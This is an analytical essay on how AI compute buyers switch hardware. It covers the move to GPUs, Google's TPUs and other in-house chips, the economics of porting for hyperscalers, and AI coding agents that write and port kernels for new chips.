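Switching was easy after AlexNet won, partly because GPUs were cheap. Gamers had already paid for most of their development, so the economies of scale that had helped Intel defeat Alpha now favored the newcomer. A student could try a GPU for a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia would keep improving its cards whether or not AI researchers bought any. Photonic and analog accelerators have no market comparable to gaming today, so their first AI customers or their investors have to pay for their development.

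Researchers also had little existing code to move. Coates and colleagues noted that deep-learning systems relied on just a few major operations, and Krizhevsky could write the necessary kernels himself. Vision teams that adopted neural networks no longer needed much of their hand-designed software. Researchers could also leave everything except the heavy arithmetic on the CPU. Today's models still rely on a few main operations, but developers expect a new accelerator to support hundreds of PyTorch functions, and companies have years of CUDA code. A large training run also needs software that coordinates thousands of chips.

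The teams that moved to GPUs were small enough to choose their own hardware. AlexNet had three authors, and if their experiment had failed, they would have lost two gaming cards and some months of work. University groups and start-ups can still take such risks with a new device. A frontier laboratory risks far more, because it has to reserve power, buildings and chips long before a training run begins.

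Moving to GPUs brought a large and immediate gain, since researchers could run an experiment in a day instead of weeks. A device that delivered 20 to 50 times the performance per dollar of a GPU would also bring a large and immediate gain, but one whose advantage was only theoretical might not.

Finally, the contest made the result hard to dismiss. Every team had the same images and the same test, and AlexNet won by almost 11 percentage points. Public benchmarks such as InferenceX now serve part of this purpose, so buyers would quickly learn about a much better device that could run popular models. Training the best model on new hardware, as happened with AlexNet, would be harder today. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards in less than a week in 2012, but a model trained on a new device would now have to compete with models that laboratories train on many thousands of chips.

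## Google's TPUs and other chips that cloud companies design for themselves

While university researchers were moving to GPUs, Google was designing its own chip for neural networks. A company that sells chips has to win over programmers, who want software that already works, which in AI usually means CUDA. Google didn't have to do this because it owned the neural networks, the framework they were written in and the data centers that ran them, and its users had no reason to care which chip it used. Its engineers only had to make a few programs run well on the chip.

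Google put its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) into service in 2015. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon by the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

### A chip for voice search

Google considered special chips as early as 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), but only a few programs would have benefited, and they could run almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013, however, Google forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would require it to double its data centers. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google bought GPUs for training and started an urgent project to build its own chip for inference, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The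 team designed and built the chip and had it running in data centers within 15 months.

The engineers kept the design simple to save time. The TPU had about a dozen instructions and came on a card that fitted into a disk slot in Google's existing servers. It calculated with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. An 8-bit multiplier can use a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

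Most of the arithmetic took place in a grid of 256 by 256 cells called a systolic array, a design that dates from around 1980. Each cell holds one of the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. In each clock cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by the input arriving from the left and adds the result to the total arriving from above. It then passes the input to the right and the new total down.

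Suppose an array has only two rows and two columns, with weights of 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Multiplying the input (5, 6) by these weights takes three cycles.

| Cycle | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top cell receives 5 and passes down 5 × 2 = 10 | Idle |
| 2 | The bottom cell receives 6 and outputs 10 + 6 × 3 = 28 | The top cell receives 5 and passes down 5 × 1 = 5 |
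| 3 | Free for the next input | The bottom cell receives 6 and outputs 5 + 6 × 4 = 29 |

The next input can enter the top left cell in cycle 2, so all the cells are soon busy. The design saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic, and in the full array each input the chip reads passes through 256 cells. The TPU had 65,536 cells, each of which could do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, so its peak speed was 92 trillion operations a second.

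### Gains over the CPUs and GPUs of 2015

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centers. They used six programs representing 95% of Google's demand for neural-network inference. The table gives each chip's speed relative to the CPU.

| Program | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network A | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected network B | 0.3 | 18.5 |
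| Recurrent network A | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Recurrent network B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network A | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional network B | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 |

On average, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU, partly because the programs had to respond to users quickly. One program had to answer 99% of requests within seven milliseconds, which left the GPU too little time to collect requests into large, efficient batches. Within that limit, the GPU reached only 37% of its maximum output, while the TPU reached 80%.

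The recurrent networks gained least because the TPU's memory was slow, supplying 34 billion bytes a second. One of these networks did 64 multiply-and-add pairs for each byte of weights. Counting each pair as two operations, the roofline formula gives a maximum of 4.4 trillion operations a second. The network reached 3.7 trillion, or 4% of the chip's peak. With the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have been about three times as fast on average, but the engineers had no time to design the connection to it.

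The TPU's theoretical speed was 33 times the GPU's, so Google's programs got a little under half of that advantage. The switch still made sense because Google could save a great deal and switching took little work. The six programs had 100 to 1,500 lines of code each, mostly in Google's own framework, TensorFlow, and the company could prepare them for the TPU without outside help.

Google kept its chip prices secret and used power consumption as a stand-in for cost. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server. If cost followed power, the gain equals about seven years of progress at today's trend rate, close to the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But the comparison favored the TPU, because the GPU, Nvidia's K80, used a design from 2012 and had no fast 8-bit mode. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its P40, on sale since 2016, ran inference about twice as fast as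 the TPU, though it used more power.

### Training chips, XLA and JAX

The first TPU couldn't train models, because training makes adjustments too small for 8-bit whole numbers to represent. Google introduced a training version in 2017. It used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with less precision, and had much faster memory and direct links to other TPUs. Google began renting these chips to outside customers in 2018.

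Later generations followed every one to three years. The sixth, Trillium, had 4.7 times the peak speed of the TPU v5e, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The seventh, Ironwood, can link 9,216 chips in one system. Google has announced four eighth-generation systems in 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). One of them, the TPU 8i Max, puts two chips in one package and has twice the computing speed and memory bandwidth of the TPU 8i. Google has not given a price or launch date for the TPU 8i Max (Rijo, 2026, *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*).

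TPUs depend on the compiler XLA instead of CUDA, and Google's researchers mostly use XLA through the framework JAX. To compile a model, JAX runs the researcher's Python function with placeholders that have a size and a number format but no values. It records every operation and gives XLA the list. XLA merges small operations, cuts the matrices into pieces that fit the systolic array and plans when to copy each piece into the chip's fast memory. If the researcher specifies how to divide the matrices among several TPUs, XLA also adds the communication between them.

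Itanium's compiler struggled because it couldn't predict which data would arrive late. Compiling is easier for XLA because neural networks repeat the same regular operations and TPU software controls the fast memory directly. However, XLA normally requires the size of every matrix in advance and must recompile for a new size.

Matrix size also affects a TPU's speed. The first TPU needed nine steps to cover a 600-by-600 matrix with its 256-by-256 array, and it wasted about 39% of the array's capacity because the matrix didn't fill the last row and column of tiles. Google calculated that a 512-by-512 array would need only four steps but that each would take four times as long, raising the total from 18 to 32 microseconds. A model with dimensions chosen for a GPU can therefore run poorly on a TPU even if the compiler works perfectly.

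Google had avoided CUDA inside the company, but outside customers faced a different obstacle to switching. Most used PyTorch, and Mince and colleagues found in 2023 that it worked badly on TPUs. To get good performance, they had to learn JAX and rewrite their models in it.

### Trainium, MTIA and Maia

Amazon has come closest to repeating Google's success. It launched Inferentia, a chip for inference, in 2019 and later added Trainium for training. In October 2025 its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), started up Project Rainier, a cluster with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for training Anthropic's Claude models, according to Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia* (2025). AWS deployed more than a million chips in 2025, according to its slides (AWS, 2026). Anthropic alone now uses more than a million Trainium chips. Uber is testing Trainium3, and Pinterest plans to train and run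 models on Trainium under a $4 billion agreement with AWS that lasts until 2031.

Software has been Amazon's main difficulty. The company has connected its chips to PyTorch in three ways since 2019, according to AWS documentation. AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025) show that, as late as June 2025, the package didn't support PyTorch's compiler or its two standard methods for spreading training over many chips. AWS is now ending support for that version, so customers who adapted their programs to it have to adapt them again. Amazon plans to make Trainium4 compatible with Nvidia's links between chips so that customers can combine the two companies' hardware.

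Meta and Microsoft started later. Meta abandoned an early inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small-scale trial and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its later MTIA chips, which run recommendation models. It still relies on other companies' chips too, including AMD's MI350X, which it has used for training work.

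Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023. The next one, Maia 200, was due in 2025 but arrived in January 2026, when Microsoft said it offered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its data centers. At the trend rate, a 30% gain equals only eight months of progress, so a six-month delay can cancel most of the benefit of designing a chip. Even if CUDA is no longer an obstacle, a company that designs its own chips has to keep up with Nvidia's schedule every year.

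### TPUs in other companies' data centers

According to TechInformed, Google gave outside customers much more access to TPUs after 2022, when its cloud division gained more control over sales. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to start running in 2026. Google then began selling the chips for use in customers' own data centers, but *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, July 2026) reported that Google was keeping most of them for itself.

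Google gained several large TPU customers that October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Meta now uses TPUs to run AI models for its products, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* in Tom's Hardware. By November, Google's chip business had nearly 100 customers.

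Anthropic is by far the most committed of them. According to its filing for a stock-market listing, roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments are tied to TPUs. But Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google may buy another $10 billion of shares. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic too. These investments make Anthropic's orders weaker evidence that TPUs and Trainium can win customers on merit. Meta's and OpenAI's decisions are stronger evidence, since both companies compete with Google in AI and could buy GPUs instead.

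### What TorchTPU and TorchNeuron change

Google's first attempt to support PyTorch on TPUs, in 2020, required users to mark which parts of a program to compile, compiled them slowly and couldn't run operations one at a time. Lee Howes, who leads engineering on Google's new version, said, "Getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," according to The Stack.

Google and Meta released that new version, TorchTPU, as open source in October 2026. The main change for users is that they can now move a model to a TPU by replacing `model.to("cuda")` with `model.to("tpu")` (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). Researchers can run operations one at a time while debugging, then compile the model for speed. TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, and its developers checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run without modification.

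Simpson warns, however, that the one-line change won't bring peak performance, because a model's dimensions, its operations and the way it is divided among chips may all suit GPUs better. Kernels also remain specific to TPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) points out, so a company with its own CUDA kernels still has to replace them. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that in Google's tests, training with TorchTPU worked on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips. The training used up to 52% of the chips' peak speed, which is respectable, on a small language model that Google chose.

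Amazon released a public test version of its counterpart, TorchNeuron, in the same week. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) describes a similar one-line change and a language called NKI for writing custom kernels. TorchNeuron works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (PyTorchKR, 2026) explains that TorchNeuron also has to recompile a model for every new input size, so AWS recommends padding inputs to a few fixed sizes. If a server pads a text of 1,100 tokens to 2,048, for example, 46% of the positions it processes are empty.

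Amazon's own tests give some idea of what TorchNeuron lacks. In August, Amazon ran PyTorch's test suite on it and recorded about 154,000 results, according to Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026). Amazon had deliberately excluded about 39,000 of the tests, or a quarter. About 22,000 of those involved operations that the chip doesn't directly support. Many of the tests cover features that few programs use, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of programs would fail, but a customer can't assume that an unusual model will work.

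The software is also changing quickly. Release notes from AWS (2026) report that the October version served one of OpenAI's open models up to 2.5 times as fast as the August version. The same release changed the default number format in two matrix-multiplication kernels, which alters their results without producing an error. Customers who update for the extra speed therefore have to recheck their models' answers.

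PyTorch's developers have made this work easier for every chip maker, including start-ups with new kinds of chips, by adding official ways to connect new hardware. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon has also contributed code that separates several PyTorch features from Nvidia's GPUs.

### In-house chips' share of compute and their cost

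Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. In-house chips therefore probably provide between 20% and 40%. This is compatible with Nvidia's share of over 90% of data-center GPU sales, because TPUs and Trainium aren't GPUs. The true share of in-house chips is somewhat higher than Epoch AI's data show, because its list of chips leaves out MTIA and Maia, according to its methodology. Epoch AI (2026) also attributes all TPUs to Google, so its estimates of who owns the chips are becoming less reliable as Google sells more of them.

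Independent comparisons of cost are scarcer. The best is SemiAnalysis' Qwen3.5 test, in which Ironwood produced up to 50% more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200, a lead equal to about one year of progress at the trend rate. Deepgram, a speech-technology company, reports that Trainium processes about 60% more audio per dollar than its existing GPUs. However, Deepgram made the measurement itself after working with AWS for several months, and Amazon published it in the announcement of TorchNeuron.

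Some of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit rather than from better engineering. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs it $10,000 to produce sells for about $40,000. A company that made an equally good chip at the same production cost would get four times the performance per dollar, before paying for design, software and its manufacturing partners' profits. A fourfold gain equals three and a half years of progress, but a company can make this saving only once, and Nvidia could partly match it by cutting its prices.

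### Two years inside Google, more than a decade outside

Google had a working chip about two years after its voice-search forecast, but took more than a decade to make TPUs convenient for PyTorch users outside Google. For the first three years, outside customers could not rent one. A company with enough computing work of its own can therefore gain a large advantage from a new device long before other buyers get more compute per dollar.

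Google could also pay for software development while its chips were already useful. Every TPU had a customer before it was made, and voice search and Google's other products repaid the cost of each compiler improvement. A start-up like Graphcore had to finish its software before most customers would buy its chips, and investors covered its losses until then.

A hyperscaler could introduce an analog or photonic chip in much the same way, starting with inference for a few heavily used models, writing software for those models alone and keeping GPUs for everything else. The first TPU also shows that models can tolerate some loss of precision, as they would have to on many analog chips. But TPUs calculate digitally, so an 8-bit multiplication gives the same result every time, while an analog chip's results vary with electrical noise and temperature. Engineers would therefore have to adapt the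 models to errors that Google never had to deal with.

The TPU also happened to suit models that didn't exist when Google designed it. In July 2016, fully connected and recurrent networks made up 90% of the work on Google's TPUs. Google's researchers introduced the transformer a year later. Like the earlier networks, it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so later TPUs could run it without a completely new design. A device built around a narrower set of operations could lose its guaranteed customer as soon as that customer's researchers found a better model that relied on other operations.

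## How a few very large buyers change the cost of switching

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Only part of this money pays for chips. Google, for example, put about 65% of its technical spending that quarter into servers and networking and the rest into data centers. Even so, each company's hardware budget is thousands of times that of the small buyer in the earlier example.

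Nvidia's accounts also show how concentrated demand is. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56% of the data-center total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The rest came from smaller AI clouds and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's finance chief had already said in August that hyperscalers accounted for only around half of data-center sales, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*. But demand is more concentrated than this split suggests, because AI clouds such as CoreWeave rent much of their capacity to Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

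In the six months to July, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $78 billion in total. Some direct customers only assemble servers for other companies, so we can't tell from these figures who uses the chips. The largest direct customer's share of quarterly revenue fell from 23% to 16% in a year. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* points out that Nvidia still has good reason to look for new customers, since some of the biggest may buy less over time.

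### The switching sum for a $10 billion buyer

With the threefold device from the earlier example, the small buyer would have spent $20 million on switching to save $3.3 million over two years. A company that spends $10 billion a year would save $3.3 billion with the same device over the same period. If the porting work is the same, switching still costs $20 million, which the company recovers in less than five days.

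The table shows the smallest delivered advantage that would repay $20 million of porting within two years.

| Yearly spending on compute | Smallest advantage worth switching for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | None is large enough |
| $20 million | 2 times |
| $100 million | 1.11 times |
| $1 billion | 1.01 times |
| $10 billion | 1.001 times |

A large buyer can also afford better software. If it spent another $200 million and raised the delivered share from 40% to 80%, its two-year saving would grow from $3.3 billion to $11.7 billion.

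Porting costs rise much more slowly than spending because engineers write a kernel once and can then run it on any number of chips. The number of kernels a company needs depends on how varied its models are. Suppose a laboratory runs one family of models with 50 important kernels, each costing $200,000 to write and tune. The total of $10 million comes to $50 a chip for a laboratory with 200,000 chips and $50,000 a chip for one with 200.

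A company with few models also has fewer combinations of software to test. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's optimizations still work together only for some models, number formats and network layouts. A cloud provider's customers may try any combination, while a laboratory that serves one model in one format needs only a few combinations to work.

The $20 million figure is probably too low for a company this size, which has to adapt each new model and check the results on many thousands of chips. But even if the whole move cost $1 billion, a delivered advantage of just over 5% would repay it in two years. Poor reliability or too little manufacturing capacity is therefore more likely than the cost of porting to stop a very large buyer from switching.

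### AMD's contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and Meta signed a contract of the same size in February 2026. Anthropic ordered up to two gigawatts of chips in July (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). All three contracts are for the MI450 family, which includes the MI455X. Anthropic was already using the older MI355X, and its head of compute had got the company's software for running Claude working on AMD's hardware in a weekend, with help from an AI agent.

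AMD is partly funding two of these orders with its own shares. OpenAI and Meta can each acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, if they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. At the last target of $600, each customer's full allotment would be worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues calculate that this would refund up to about 105% of what the customer paid for the hardware, which implies a hardware price of around $91 billion, or $15 billion a gigawatt.

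Neither customer can count on the full refund, because it depends on AMD's share price as well as on their own purchases. The shares move part of the cost from the buyer to AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes shrink, but they don't improve the chips. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a promising technology to make this kind of payment to early adopters. A start-up could offer shares too, but a customer would have less reason to trust their value.

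AMD also plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Like Google's and Amazon's stakes in the company, these terms make the orders weaker evidence that buyers prefer the chips on merit. The orders are better evidence that porting costs no longer deter the largest buyers, since a refund on chips would be of little use to a company that couldn't run its models on them.

### Cerebras and Groq

OpenAI has also placed a large order for a more unusual chip, made by the American company Cerebras. Each chip fills a whole silicon wafer and keeps its data in fast memory on the chip itself. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, in a deal then worth more than $10 billion. Four weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that ran on them.

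In December 2025, Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, whose chips also keep data in on-chip memory, and to hire much of Groq's staff. At its conference the following March, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, which goes into Nvidia's own racks. Shan and colleagues explain that when a model generates text, the LPX runs the layers between the attention steps, while GPUs handle the attention. AMD has since announced a deal with Cerebras to use different chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer.

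In arrangements like these, the new chip needs software for only one stage of the work, and the GPUs do everything it can't do well. Nvidia's customers can also use Groq's design without leaving Nvidia. If Nvidia bought a much better device in the same way, its existing sales and software would help the device spread quickly. But Nvidia would set the price and could keep much of the gain in compute per dollar as profit.

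### From announcement to working capacity

| Contract | Announced | First capacity | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and AMD | October 2025 | First gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026 | 9–15 months |
| Meta and AMD | February 2026 | First gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026 | 4–10 months |
| Anthropic and AMD | July 2026 | First gigawatt due in the first half of 2027 | 5–11 months |
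| OpenAI and Cerebras | January 2026 | First model in February 2026, with the rest in stages through 2028 | 1 month to about 3 years |

The AMD timelines are planned, and the chips were already well into development when the customers signed. In late July 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI's announcement, AMD was still having trouble producing the racks. Under the Cerebras contract, OpenAI took a month to get a first product, one small model, running on existing machines, but the whole order will take about three years to fill.

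### Limited supplies of memory and chips

A buyer can decide to switch faster than factories can supply the new chips. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory and manufacturing. By October, according to secwatch.observer, they stood at $390 billion, more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at that quarter's rate. Even Nvidia can't get all the supply it wants. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the year to January 2028 and called this a "supply-constrained outlook".

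AMD needs the same kinds of memory as Nvidia and also buys its chips and packaging from TSMC. It had planned to give each MI455X up to a terabyte of additional, slower memory but has dropped the plan, probably because of the shortage, according to Shan and colleagues. Chips that keep all their data in on-chip memory avoid part of the problem. A photonic or analog device might avoid more of it, but its maker would first have to build up production from almost nothing.

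Shortages can also help newcomers. A company that can't get enough Nvidia chips may accept slightly worse ones from another supplier, and it will put more effort into the software for those chips once it owns them.

### The trouble with Helios

Helios is AMD's first system to join 72 GPUs in one rack, as Nvidia has done since the GB200. Signals between the GPUs and the switches weaken so much that up to 85% of the links need extra circuits to restore them, which means more than 550 of these parts in each rack. AMD also copied a cable layout that had made Nvidia's earlier racks hard to assemble. Nvidia dropped this layout for Rubin, too late for AMD to do the same.

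Shan and colleagues count 10,368 pairs of copper wires in a Helios rack. If one pair in 100,000 were faulty, about one rack in ten would have a fault. A gigawatt of capacity takes thousands of racks, so small defects can delay a whole data center, and the porting work doesn't shorten that delay.

Bad experiences with early hardware can also have lasting consequences. Microsoft, one of the world's largest buyers, dropped AMD after the MI300X, released in 2023, because of unreliable memory and poor software, and it skipped the next two chips. It has now announced that it will use AMD's Helios, though Shan and colleagues think this is mostly to serve OpenAI.

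### Long contracts and Nvidia's response

Large buyers commit to purchases years ahead. At the end of September, Google had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These agreements cover energy and data-center equipment as well as chips, and many probably support Google's own TPUs. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division, which also has its own chips, would install two million more Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive.

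Financing can tie a customer to a supplier even if the customer's software would run on any hardware. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned campus in Ohio. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. OpenAI's leases there run for 20 years and cover 4.25 gigawatts, about 70% as much as its AMD contract. The first building should open in the year ending January 2029, so the agreement reserves space for chips that Nvidia has not yet designed.

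Nvidia also improves its products in response to competitors. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks of memory and Nvidia's Rubin has eight, but Nvidia pressed its suppliers to make Rubin's memory run 40% faster than AMD's, so AMD leads in memory bandwidth by only 6%. The MI455X also has a 14% higher peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which equals about four months of progress at the trend rate. A rival with leads this small can lose them by shipping a few months late. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

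Nvidia could also cut its prices substantially, because its products sell for about four times what they cost to produce. So far there is little sign that it is doing so. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% this quarter, but Shilov attributes a change in its pricing strategy for the next financial year to rising costs. Nvidia would have to sell below production cost to match a device with a twelvefold delivered advantage.

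### The risk of a failed training run

A laboratory that trains a model on a new device may have to start again on GPUs, as DeepSeek did after its attempt with Huawei's chips. Suppose the training run would cost $R$ on GPUs. On a device with a delivered advantage of $k \times u$, the attempt costs $R/(k \times u)$, and there is a probability $p$ that it fails and the laboratory has to pay $R$ as well. The attempt saves money on average only if

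$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{k \times u}$$

With a delivered advantage of 1.2, a one-in-six chance of failure cancels the saving. A twelvefold advantage makes the attempt worthwhile unless the chance of failure exceeds 11 in 12. Delays lower both limits, to one in 12 and 11 in 24 if the lost time costs the laboratory as much as the run itself.

This condition doesn't depend on the buyer's total spending. A huge budget makes the cost of porting relatively small, but it doesn't make a risky training run more worthwhile. Large buyers therefore have good reason to try a new device on inference first, where they can move a small share of requests to it and return them to GPUs if something goes wrong.

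### A handful of decisions

Concentration can speed up adoption because a new device needs only one large customer. If Amazon moved a tenth of its 2026 capital spending to a new device, the $22 billion order would pay for a great deal of software. Amazon wouldn't have to wait for other companies to move first, so it would largely avoid the coordination problem that keeps small buyers in place. The four largest spenders also need to economize. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion.

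The same concentration means a new supplier has very few customers to approach, and one team inside a company can decide the outcome. Most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a special version with half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, which are also smaller. By these figures, it has a third of the standard chip's memory. Engineers responsible for recommendation models chose this version before Meta set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. Shan and colleagues, who would prefer AMD to persuade Meta to take the standard chip, report that TBD Lab has no interest in the special version. Several of the largest buyers also design their own chips and may not want to strengthen another supplier.

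How these effects balance depends partly on whether the buyers decide independently. If six companies each had a 30% chance of adopting a device in a given year and decided independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one adopted it. If they all relied on the same tests and worried about the same factory, the chance could be close to 30%. The real figure is probably in between, since the companies look at much of the same evidence but have different models, finances and relations with Nvidia.

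The contracts so far suggest that at least one large buyer will try almost any credible device, especially if the supplier shares the risk. They give less reason to expect that a trial will quickly grow into a large share of the world's compute. A buyer that adopts a much better device early may take most of the supply for several years, which would leave everyone else's compute per dollar almost unchanged.

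## AI coding agents that write and port kernels

Porting costs burden small buyers most, because they can't spread the cost of a few dozen specialists over hundreds of thousands of chips. AI coding agents could cut porting costs for everyone. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again without a person directing each step. Some companies report that agents now take hours or days to write kernels that used to take experts weeks or months. Agents have been much less reliable on unfamiliar chips, though.

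### From specification to finished kernel

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that AMD built to test agents on its GPUs. One task is to speed up a kernel for RMS normalization, which divides each number in a row by the square root of the average of the row's squared values. Language models use this operation to keep their numbers at a steady size.

The agent starts with a specification, which includes the existing kernel, the required accuracy and notes on the target chip. It writes a candidate kernel and tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the agent uses the error messages to correct its code.

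The test program then tests the kernel's correctness by running it on five sizes of input, from 32 by 128 numbers to 512 by 4,096, and comparing the answers with those of a more precise calculation. It accepts differences of about 1%. To measure speed, it runs the kernel ten times to warm up the chip and then times 100 more runs.

A profiler can help the agent decide what to change. The original kernel goes through the data twice, once to add up the squares and once to divide. If the profiler shows that the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, the agent might merge the two passes so that the kernel reads each number only once. The agent then compiles, tests and times the new version. In AMD's benchmark, agents are told to try up to three versions and are stopped after an hour.

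Much of an agent's success comes from this feedback. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could write 210 operations in Triton for an Nvidia A100. With one attempt at each and no feedback, the model got 41% right. With five independent attempts at each, it got 57% right at least once. As an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it got 87% right.

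### How Meta's KernelEvolve searches for faster kernels

Meta has Nvidia and AMD GPUs, several generations of its own MTIA chips and more than 1,500 recommendation models. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by a Meta team, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip. At that rate, one engineer would need 6 to 26 years to write kernels for 160 common PyTorch operations for each new chip.

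A missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one. Meta's models prepare data using over 200 operations, such as shortening a user's history or sorting values into ranges. If one of these operations has no kernel for Meta's MTIA chips, the company may have to run the preparation on separate CPU servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a service that has to respond within 100 milliseconds.

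KernelEvolve is an agent system that Meta built to write these kernels. It arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new kernel branches off from the one it modifies. One of its search methods is Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has barely tried. In the textbook version, the search continues from the branch with the highest value of

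$$\text{average score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials, $n$ is the number on that branch and $c$ sets how much the search favors exploration. Suppose 20 kernels on one branch average a 1.5-fold speedup, two on another average 1.3-fold, and $c$ is 0.5. The first branch scores 1.70 and the second 1.92, so the search tries the second branch next.

The system also varies the information it gives the language model for writing the next kernel. Meta explains that the model may receive the history of the kernel it is modifying, the results of that kernel's siblings, or both. If the search stalls, the model can start again with no history, which helps it move away from a design that small changes can't improve.

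MTIA's manuals aren't public, so no outside language model has been trained on them. Meta put them in a library that KernelEvolve searches as it works. If the profiler shows that a kernel is waiting for memory, for example, the system retrieves the pages about the chip's memory. It also saves successful techniques in the library so that later searches can start with them.

KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 160 PyTorch operations on three kinds of chip. It also wrote correct kernels that were faster than PyTorch's for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks from Stanford. In Meta's services, it sped up training of one advertising model on MTIA by more than 25%. On Nvidia's GPUs, it raised the output of another advertising model by more than 60%, even though that model already used PyTorch's compiler and Nvidia's libraries.

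These are Meta's own figures, and the two advertising models are probably among its best results. At the trend rate, performance per dollar takes about 14 months to improve by 60%. But this 60% gain was on Nvidia's hardware, so it made Nvidia's chips harder to replace.

### Anthropic's ports to AMD

At *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), an AMD event in July, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described the company's first attempt to run Claude on AMD's MI355X. AMD had lent Anthropic a rack of the chips, and Anthropic expected a long project. One engineer connected Claude to the rack, told it to get the machine working and left it running over the weekend. Brown said a graph of the model's performance kept "going up and up and up". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said Anthropic had turned down AMD's help.

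Brown didn't say how fast the model ran by Monday or how that compared with Nvidia's chips. Even with a rising graph, the final speed could be well below what customers need.

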